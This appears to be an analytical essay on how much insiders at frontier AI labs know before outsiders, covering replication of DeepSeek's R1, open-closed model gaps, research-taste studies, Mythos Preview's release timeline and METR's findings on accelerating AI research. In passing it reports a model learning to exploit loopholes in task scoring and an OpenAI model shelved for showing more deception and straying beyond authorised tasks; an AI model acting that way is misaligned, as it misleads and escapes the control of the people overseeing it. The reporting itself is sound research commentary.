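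Another is choosing the data mixture, the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text used in training. Even developers who give their models away guard this closely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with its full data recipe. Companies have commercial reasons for this and probably legal ones, since much of the text is under copyright. The recipe itself is private information, but finding a good one may well take judgement that nobody has written down.

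Designing tasks for reinforcement learning may be a third kind of know-how that stays in the labs. A useful task is hard enough to teach the model something and has answers that a program can score reliably. If the scoring has a loophole, the model will learn to exploit it. An engineer who has read thousands of failed attempts probably spots a bad task sooner than one who has only read about them.

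The last is judging which small experiments to trust. Labs try ideas on small models because large runs are expensive, but some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, or break it. Moonshot's training became unstable only when the company scaled up a training algorithm that had worked well in smaller models. Most of the computing power AI labs buy goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Technical reports describe the final recipe but seldom the failures, so readers learn what worked at one scale but not how the lab knew it would.

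### Catching up with o1

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a good test because OpenAI disclosed so little about it. When OpenAI released the preview version on 12 September 2024, it said that the model had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and that performance improved with more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, so rivals could not simply copy the model.

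DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML coding benchmark, puts the delay at 4.3 months because R1 matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that combined several benchmarks into one score. R1 started 12 points behind on that score, and DeepSeek closed the gap with a revised version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Several other companies had released reasoning models by then.

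Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computation used to train OpenAI's o1, though it calls its figure for o1 a "speculative guesstimate". In biology, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

These delays are much shorter than the twenty years the sapphire work took. Rivals knew that such models could be built, as the later bomb programmes knew that a bomb could be, and they got much better feedback than the sapphire physicists did. Someone training a reasoning model can test it on a few hundred mathematics problems and see the same day whether it has improved. With feedback like that, trial and error can replace much of the teaching.

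### What DeepSeek published, and who could use it

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, along with a paper on its methods. In an early version of the work, the model practised on problems whose answers a simple program could check. For each problem, it wrote a group of $G$ answers, and the program gave each one a reward $r_i$. DeepSeek then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

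$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

The training made answers more likely if their $A_i$ was positive and less likely if it was negative. DeepSeek called this group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The paper also described the later stages of training and two approaches that had failed. DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code.

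Within days, a group at Berkeley reported that a small model trained in a similar way, for about $30, had learned to check its own work on a number puzzle. Getting the method to work on a large model was harder. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University described their attempt in *DAPO*. They started with the same 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the researchers' first run, using GRPO as published, reached only 30. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details.

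They then found four changes that made up the difference. The most valuable was to keep drawing new problems until every one in the batch had some right answers and some wrong ones. If the model gets a problem right every time, or wrong every time, every reward equals the mean, so under the formula the model learns nothing from that problem. As training goes on, the model gets more problems right every time, so it learns from less of each batch. With all four changes, their model scored 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. They published their code and data.

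The written method was not enough, just as the papers on the laser had not been. But the team worked out what was missing in about eight weeks and, as far as their paper shows, without a visit from DeepSeek. People could discover the missing details and write them down, whether DeepSeek had withheld them or had not thought to mention them. Engineers at Chinese AI companies talk to one another, so the team may have had hints that are not in the paper.

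### How far behind the open models are

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their best models, so the gap between the best open-weight and closed models roughly tracks how fast others catch up.

People measure the gap between open and closed models in several ways. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model first passing some score on a benchmark and an open one doing so. It separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the gap in hacking ability, as has Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an Epoch AI index. The newest estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026),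 which counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Estimate | What it covers | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
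| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

The higher figure for private benchmarks is probably closer to the truth. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test, deliberately or not, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. However, private tests can be biased against open models, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

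Whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking depends on how it is measured. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues find that open developers catch up faster each time the field changes direction. Open developers needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 and 6 months to match two closed models from late 2025 on agentic work. This finding rests on a small number of cases, and the benchmarks were chosen partly by taste. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single figure for the gap because it hides which abilities open models have matched.

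### Why a short gap proves little

At least four things besides know-how affect the gap, so even if it is six months, some lab's know-how could be worth more than that.

The gap overstates the difference in know-how because it also reflects a difference in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Either company could know everything Anthropic's staff know and still be behind, because it can't afford the same experiments or the same final training run. Epoch AI also points out that a rival who understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. That would account for nearly all of the shortest gaps in the table. Some followers must therefore be starting before the release of the model they are supposedly copying, or adding quick improvements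 to models they have already trained.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, has the opposite effect. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens that way. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, one of which scored 72.6 percent on the AIME math exam, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation saves a poorer company several times its computing costs.

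A company that distils can match a model without learning how to make one. In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) call what a trained model has absorbed "tacit machine knowledge". Nobody can spell it out, but unlike a craftsman's skill, it can be copied at once by anyone with the weights, and others can copy part of it through distillation. Distillation probably can't fully explain how other companies catch up, though. Epoch AI notes that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes a company's own large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had no access to the full reasoning behind o1's answers.

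Know-how can also travel with people, in which case we would expect a short gap even if the know-how is tacit. Shawn Wang, who co-hosts a podcast on AI engineering, described how this happens in the Bay Area in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024). He said that researchers who studied or worked together talk at San Francisco parties. They also change jobs often, and California doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. They take what they have learned with them, even if they don't take documents. His co-host Alessio Fanelli gave the example of Mistral, a French company whose founders had worked on Meta's Llama models and soon made models that were better for their size.

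This explanation works less well for DeepSeek. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the people named on its papers and reported in 2025 that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, mostly before returning to China, but that doesn't mean they had worked on o1. Nobody has mapped the contacts between AI companies as thoroughly as Collins mapped those between laser laboratories, so we can't say how often a company has matched a frontier model without help from such contacts.

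Finally, companies finish models some time before they release them (OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days), so the interval between two releases can understate the leader's advantage.

These effects work in different directions and nobody has measured most of them, so the gap can't be used to estimate how much know-how is worth. It does rule out the strongest version of the claim, because whatever know-how the frontier labs have, it has not stopped several other companies from producing comparable models within a year.

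### Do only a hundred people know how?

People in the industry sometimes say that very few people can build a leading model. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, from early 2025, a venture capitalist recalls hearing from an accomplished AI technologist that "maybe 100 people in the world" could do it. This is one unnamed person's estimate, reported second-hand, and the venture capitalist adds that the number has since grown.

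The figure of a hundred people is hard to reconcile with the number of companies that now make such models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all come within months of the frontier, and so have some American companies outside the leading three. A hundred people would have to be spread very thinly among them. Predictions that assumed know-how was scarce have also done badly. In the conversation that Schneider and Hauser published in August 2024, Fanelli expected open developers to struggle to beat GPT-4, because so much of what went into it could be learned only through long experimentation. Wang thought the gap was widening. Cloutier and colleagues find that by that December, DeepSeek's V3 had practically matched GPT-4o, a later and better version of GPT-4.

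The claim may rest on a mistaken view of what one person can know. Fanelli said that training a large model takes experts in algorithms, software systems and hardware, and that someone at OpenAI might have a unique idea but lack colleagues elsewhere who could put it to use. If so, possibly no single person knows how to build one, even at a company that builds one every few months.

The Brookings essay also makes a weaker claim, that very few people can extend what models are able to do. The record of copying can't refute this, because reproducing someone else's breakthrough is no evidence that you could have made it. Companies act as if they believe the claim, paying some researchers $5 million a year or more. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But both companies also had far more computing power than most of their rivals,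 so this history doesn't show whether they had better judgement or just tried more things.

### Research taste

On this view, the leaders might have research taste, the sense of which ideas will work before anybody has tried them. It is the best candidate for tacit knowledge in AI research. Researchers seem to acquire it through years of watching experiments succeed and fail, they find it hard to explain, and no technical report contains it. But a researcher with a famous success may have good taste or may just be the one who guessed right among many who guessed.

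Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure part of it. They mainly wanted to know whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, and needed human judgements for comparison. They had a Claude model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

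At first, when one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, another shared the preference 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement. Afterwards, researchers agreed with the two who had not been in the conversation 49 percent of the time, and agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

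For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77 percent of the time on these pairs. The best AI model matched the label 60 percent of the time.

So experienced researchers share some sense of what a good proposal looks like, at least when the difference is large. But the 77 percent measures only agreement. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers could have agreed and been wrong. One reader calculated in a comment on *TASTE* that each proposal got only about ten minutes of attention, including discussion. The recordings show that researchers disagreed most often because they expected different things of a technique or of future models, which is where good taste should help. In another 17 percent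 of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

The ten researchers came from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre, not from a frontier lab's staff, so whatever taste they shared was available outside the companies. The study can't show whether lab employees have more of it, because it did not test them as a separate group.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues showed 25 experts in language processing pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had scored better on benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, while a language model trained for the task reached 64.4 percent on the same kind of question. The pairs were difficult because all the ideas had worked well enough to be written up, and the experts were again not a sample of frontier lab staff. Still, if research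 taste is strong and widespread, the experts should have scored higher.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave people the more practical task of finding training methods that would make small models less prone to faults such as deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. They asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on the fault in question, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. Teams of five AI agents worked on the same faults for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training a model for half an hour and checking the score.

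The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without harming the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues started some agents from a human idea, and those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own.

This was an uneven test of human taste. The people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents had about 150 attempts on each fault and reported the best. The highest of that many noisy scores will be partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a direct comparison, and they say researchers at frontier labs might have had the resources and motivation to produce better ideas.

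The study does show that people who can run many cheap experiments with a clear score don't need much taste, because they can try everything plausible and keep what works. Anyone who can pay for an AI agent can now do the same for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers received. Taste should matter more when each attempt takes months and a large share of a company's chips, since nobody can make 150 attempts at a frontier training run. If insiders have an advantage in judgement that rivals can't quickly copy, it is most likely in choosing which few ideas deserve a run of that size, though none of these studies tested that choice.

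## What employees learn before everyone else

Private information is easier to measure than research taste because we can compare the dates when employees and outsiders learned it. If an employee starts using a model in February and the public hears about it in April, the employee has a two-month lead over the public. The lead over a researcher with friends at the company is shorter, and sometimes there isn't one.

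### What a job is worth in months

The estimate of 2.5 months comes from a thought experiment by Shlegeris, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. He imagines choosing between a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now and a job at a frontier lab, with the private information that an employee there would normally get. If he cared only about learning things that help make AI go well, he estimates that he would have no preference when *n* is 2.5.

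The number is therefore an estimate of the relative value of two kinds of information, not a measured delay. The crystal ball shows future news and rumours about every company, while the job gives access to one company's secrets, including some that never come out. An investor would care about different facts and would probably arrive at a different number. Shlegeris also leaves out the job's other advantages, such as using the newest models in one's own research.

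Shlegeris considers three areas and thinks employees gain most in safety. They know how their company trains models to behave as intended, what tends to go wrong and how colleagues fix it. One example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Shlegeris says very little about it is public, though a reader replied that OpenAI and Anthropic have been fairly open about it. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which is hard to judge from outside even though it isn't secret.

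Model capabilities come second, since staff can use a model before the company announces it. New algorithms and model designs come last. Shlegeris thinks few of them matter for safety, but he lists three discoveries he would have liked to know about earlier. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI was the first to know about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. He also believes OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains, which was a reason to expect slower progress.

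The evidence for the 2.5-month figure is thin. Shlegeris asked some staff at AI companies, and their median answer was similar to his. He doesn't say how many he asked or how much their answers varied, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He presumably talks to them anyway, so their agreement may partly come from shared conversations. They also had to guess how much he already knew.

He also infers from the short gap between open-weight and closed models that the companies have few important secrets, but computing power and distillation affect that gap too.

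One reader of the essay objected that employees can run experiments, so they would still learn more than someone who could only read the lab's files, even all of them. If this is right, publishing the files would not remove all of the employees' advantage. Another reader pointed out that working at a lab can make people worse informed. Staff who are sure that only their company knows how to produce some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups that later overtook them.

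### Leads with dates

A few leads are well enough documented to put in a table.

| Model | What staff had | What outsiders learned | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished pretraining in August 2022 | Release in March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early form, called Q*, by November 2023 | Preview release in September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal results in mathematics by summer 2025 | The result that summer, but no access to the model | Months, for use only |
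| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | A leak on 26 March, then test results on 7 April | 30 days, then 42 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of safety tests by late September 2026 | News on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it | Unknown for the news, no end date for use |

These are the cases people remember, so their average would not be a fair estimate of the usual lead. The dates also measure slightly different things. A model that has just finished pretraining still needs months of further work, and its builders don't yet know everything it will be able to do. Outsiders had heard rumours about Q* long before they could use o1.

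Shlegeris thinks that long leads have become less common, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, which AI Frontiers published in August 2025, predicts the opposite, arguing that the better models become at research, the more a company gains by keeping them to itself. Both could be right at different times, depending on how close the competition is.

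Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February.

The public found out by accident thirty days later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. The draft called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed." Some customers were already testing it. The files also described a retreat at an English manor where the chief executives of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. So a few outsiders with no expertise in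 AI were due to see capabilities that most AI researchers could not.

Anthropic published its test results on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, which Shlegeris rounds down to a month. It also included excerpts that staff had found striking or revealing, because formal tests often miss the subtler parts of a model's character. With these excerpts, Anthropic tried to record some of what people learn from using a model.

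Most people could not try anything similar until 9 June, when Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Insiders therefore led by 30 days on the model's existence, 42 days on its scores and about 105 days on hands-on use. These figures slightly overstate the lead on the finished model, because staff started with an early version.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). It reportedly showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Outsiders quickly learned the most important fact about the model, but they can't use it or repeat the tests. They would normally get access by waiting for the release,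 but OpenAI may never release this model. There may be more cases like it if Axios was right in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

### Checking Mythos from outside

Mythos Preview also shows how much outsiders can find out about a model they aren't allowed to use. Anthropic gave access only to partners who maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws, but sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) used public evidence to examine the two abilities separately.

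Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI found that people who had concluded the two models were equally good had looked either at tests of an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Anthropic's staff would have known which version was which.

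No public benchmark was hard enough to settle the claim about finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported at 21 organisations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

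An Anthropic employee could probably have answered the question in a few days by giving an old model and the new one the same code and the same budget. Glasswing partners could have run the same experiment, so the advantage came more from having access to the model than from working at the company.

The review also relied on people with access. Its scores came partly from AI companies' own reports, a security firm that Anthropic had given access, and the British government's testers. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Without such testers, outsiders would have had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims and the flaw counts.

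Independent measurement can also be slow. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete. On 8 May, 73 days after staff got the early version of Mythos, METR added a result for it to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR says that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and that it publishes results only once a model is public.

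### Seeing one company, and only part of it

Labs keep some projects from most of their staff, a practice known as compartmentalisation, so employees don't see everything even at their own company. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what he himself knows and what the chief executive knows, which could still leave the employee missing a good deal. An employee who says that nothing dramatic is happening may be sincere but wrong, because they may not have been told about a project at their own lab.

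Employees know much less about rival companies, and have to wait for a release like anyone else. Some companies follow rumours about their competitors closely, though, and Shlegeris says he often gets the best gossip about one company from friends at another. But companies can be badly wrong about each other. He has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about its work on reasoning while incorrectly assuming that its competitors already knew about it.

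Insiders have been surprised by public events too. Shlegeris says the success of ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it, and that DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. An employee's advance knowledge is therefore mostly about one company's models. If three companies are equally likely to make the next big advance, the employee has a one in three chance of working at the company that makes it.

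A few outsiders have used internal models from several companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June, METR staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Few employees of any one company could have compared all four. But METR's staff needed the companies' permission, and they saw less of each company than its own employees did.

### What surprised people when METR looked inside

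In autumn 2026 METR accidentally provided a rough test of the 2.5-month estimate. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. If well-connected outsiders were only a couple of months behind, this finding should not have surprised them much.

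The acceleration of AI research surprised several people who are among the best-informed outsiders. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could accelerate its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who has worked with Shlegeris at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

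Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, was not surprised, although he also lacked an employee's access. He argues that insiders had been saying for months that their private information pointed this way. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with its Opus 5.5 model. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's public risk report in August had also described a significant speed-up, though less than double.

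Anthropic's slightly different private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The small difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters because Anthropic had set that threshold at two.

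So some of the people who were surprised in November had already been told roughly the right answer, but either hadn't believed it or hadn't taken it in. They had reason to be careful, since the company had an interest in what they believed. METR provided some new facts and was also a source they trusted more.

The unreleased models did add some evidence. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, so an outsider who had guessed 1.3 was not clearly wrong.

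Outsiders cannot check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had seen it, were unsure how to put it together.

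Private facts can also make AI look less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He compares the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time with extrapolations from public benchmarks. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap must come from comparing two kinds of work, since METR says its test tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. Still, before the companies released the data, their employees had a reason for caution that readers of the public charts lacked.

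### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets offer another kind of evidence, because people risk money on what they know. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people can bet on questions such as when a company will release its next model. Early in 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

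The same report includes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket's trades are public, although the traders' names are not. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, known as wallets, as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors including each account's age, its history and the size of the bet. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets were used to bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone with another new wallet bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never used the wallet to bet again.

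There are similar stories about other releases. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

A wallet can be flagged even if its owner has no inside knowledge. The 13 new wallets may belong to fewer than 13 people, since one person can own many. The published examples are also winning bets, and we can't tell how unusual they were without knowing how many new wallets bet the same way and lost. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) covers an investigation of bets on military events, in which 152 suspicious wallets had won 97.2 percent of the time, but one of the investigators warned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets. One well-informed person's bets could therefore make many wallets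 look suspicious.

The dismissal is stronger evidence, because OpenAI investigated and had records that Unusual Whales lacked. It shows that at least one employee bet using private information. If some of the flagged wallets also belonged to staff, those people met the conditions of the test in section one.

But employees can look up release dates, because their company sets them. The suspicious trades in the report concerned release dates and Altman's job, and knowing about either doesn't help much in predicting what models will be able to do.

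These bets can also shrink employees' lead over outsiders, because an informed bet moves a price that anyone can see. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, prediction markets at first indicated they would welcome informed traders. In the browser case, though, the price movement would have given outsiders less than two days' notice.

### How much AI changes in 2.5 months

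Whether 2.5 months is a long time depends on how fast models are improving. METR's measure makes it possible to put a number on this. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. If the time horizon doubles every $D$ months, then someone with a lead of $L$ months sees models whose time horizon is longer by a factor of

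$$2^{L/D}$$

If time horizons double every four months, a 2.5-month lead multiplies the time horizon by $2^{2.5/4}$, or about 1.5. If they double every two months, the factor is about 2.4. The measured doubling time depends on the period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months.

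| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Value of a 2.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months | METR, since 2019 | 1.3 times |
| 4.3 months | METR, since 2023 | 1.5 times |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 1.6 times |
| 2.9 months | METR, since 2024 | 1.8 times |
| 2 months | Hypothetical | 2.4 times |

Faisal says that the best public models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At the current pace, an insider with a 2.5-month lead would be using a model that can do about eight days' work. That difference is real, but outsiders can still grasp it.

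The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the value of the lead between about 1.5 and 1.7. The time horizons are less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would affect both the insider's model and the outsider's, so it should mostly cancel out when we compare them.

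The calculation still overstates the insider's advantage when progress stays on trend, because an outsider can extend the trend by 2.5 months and predict what the employee learns early. The employee's lead matters most when a model departs from the trend, and in that case the calculation understates the advantage.

In early April 2026, an outsider extrapolating the trend in AI's ability to exploit software flaws would have underestimated Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff already had, by about seven months of progress. The staff were only a few weeks ahead of the public, but no trend line would have shown outsiders what they knew.

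## Forecasts and surveys: do insiders predict better?

Anthropic's staff knew about Mythos Preview weeks before outsiders did, but learning about one model early doesn't make someone good at predicting the next two years. Testing whether insiders predict better requires collecting forecasts from both groups and scoring them. Some researchers have interviewed lab employees about the future of AI without scoring their answers, and others have scored forecasts by various kinds of expert without reporting lab employees as a separate group.

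### Seven lab researchers and nine academics

The most direct comparison of beliefs comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI will automate AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, which for this study meant OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four had left such a lab, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

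Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same sequence, in which models become very good at coding, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

They disagreed about whether current methods lead there. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path of incremental improvements. The academics were divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Former lab staff had mixed views, and the people from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly expected major obstacles.

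Individuals often broke with these tendencies. A professor gave one of the plainest statements of the clear-path view, describing AI research as an enormous search through the settings that affect a model and seeing no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student argued that models can't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas those are. Despite this scepticism, the student made the bold forecast that AI would find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

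Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A former lab researcher said people inside the labs remember the old arguments for why progress would stop, and that these "just turned out to be false." Lab staff said their leaders encourage them to discuss AI that improves itself, and one thought academics who discussed it might lose funding. Another thought academics were less informed than many politicians.

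Academics agreed that their profession rewards doubt. One said that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and another said that talking about an intelligence explosion can get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics have also watched AI researchers break promises for decades. Participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia to join the labs, and sceptics said that companies that need to please investors have a reason to exaggerate.

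The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because all the explanations predict the same answers. Former employees are the most useful group because they have first-hand experience but no longer work among believers. If the experience alone were convincing, most of them should still see a clear path. Their views are mixed, which is slight evidence that the experience alone isn't convincing. But there are only four of them, and people sometimes leave a lab because they doubt its plans.

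Participants who knew the Chinese AI community said many people there were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and several Europeans said the same about Germany and Britain. Chinese companies also train strong models, so if their engineers share this scepticism, living in the San Francisco area may affect people's views as much as working on models does. Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative.

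Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 (14 percent) took part. Ten of them came through recommendations or personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Most of the others had published or presented work on subjects such as self-improving models. The academics surveyed were therefore probably more open to the idea than academics in general, and the real divide may be wider than the survey suggests.

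The counts are also uncertain. One researcher coded the interviews without a second person checking, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants into the categories used to compare the groups. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research models for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this.

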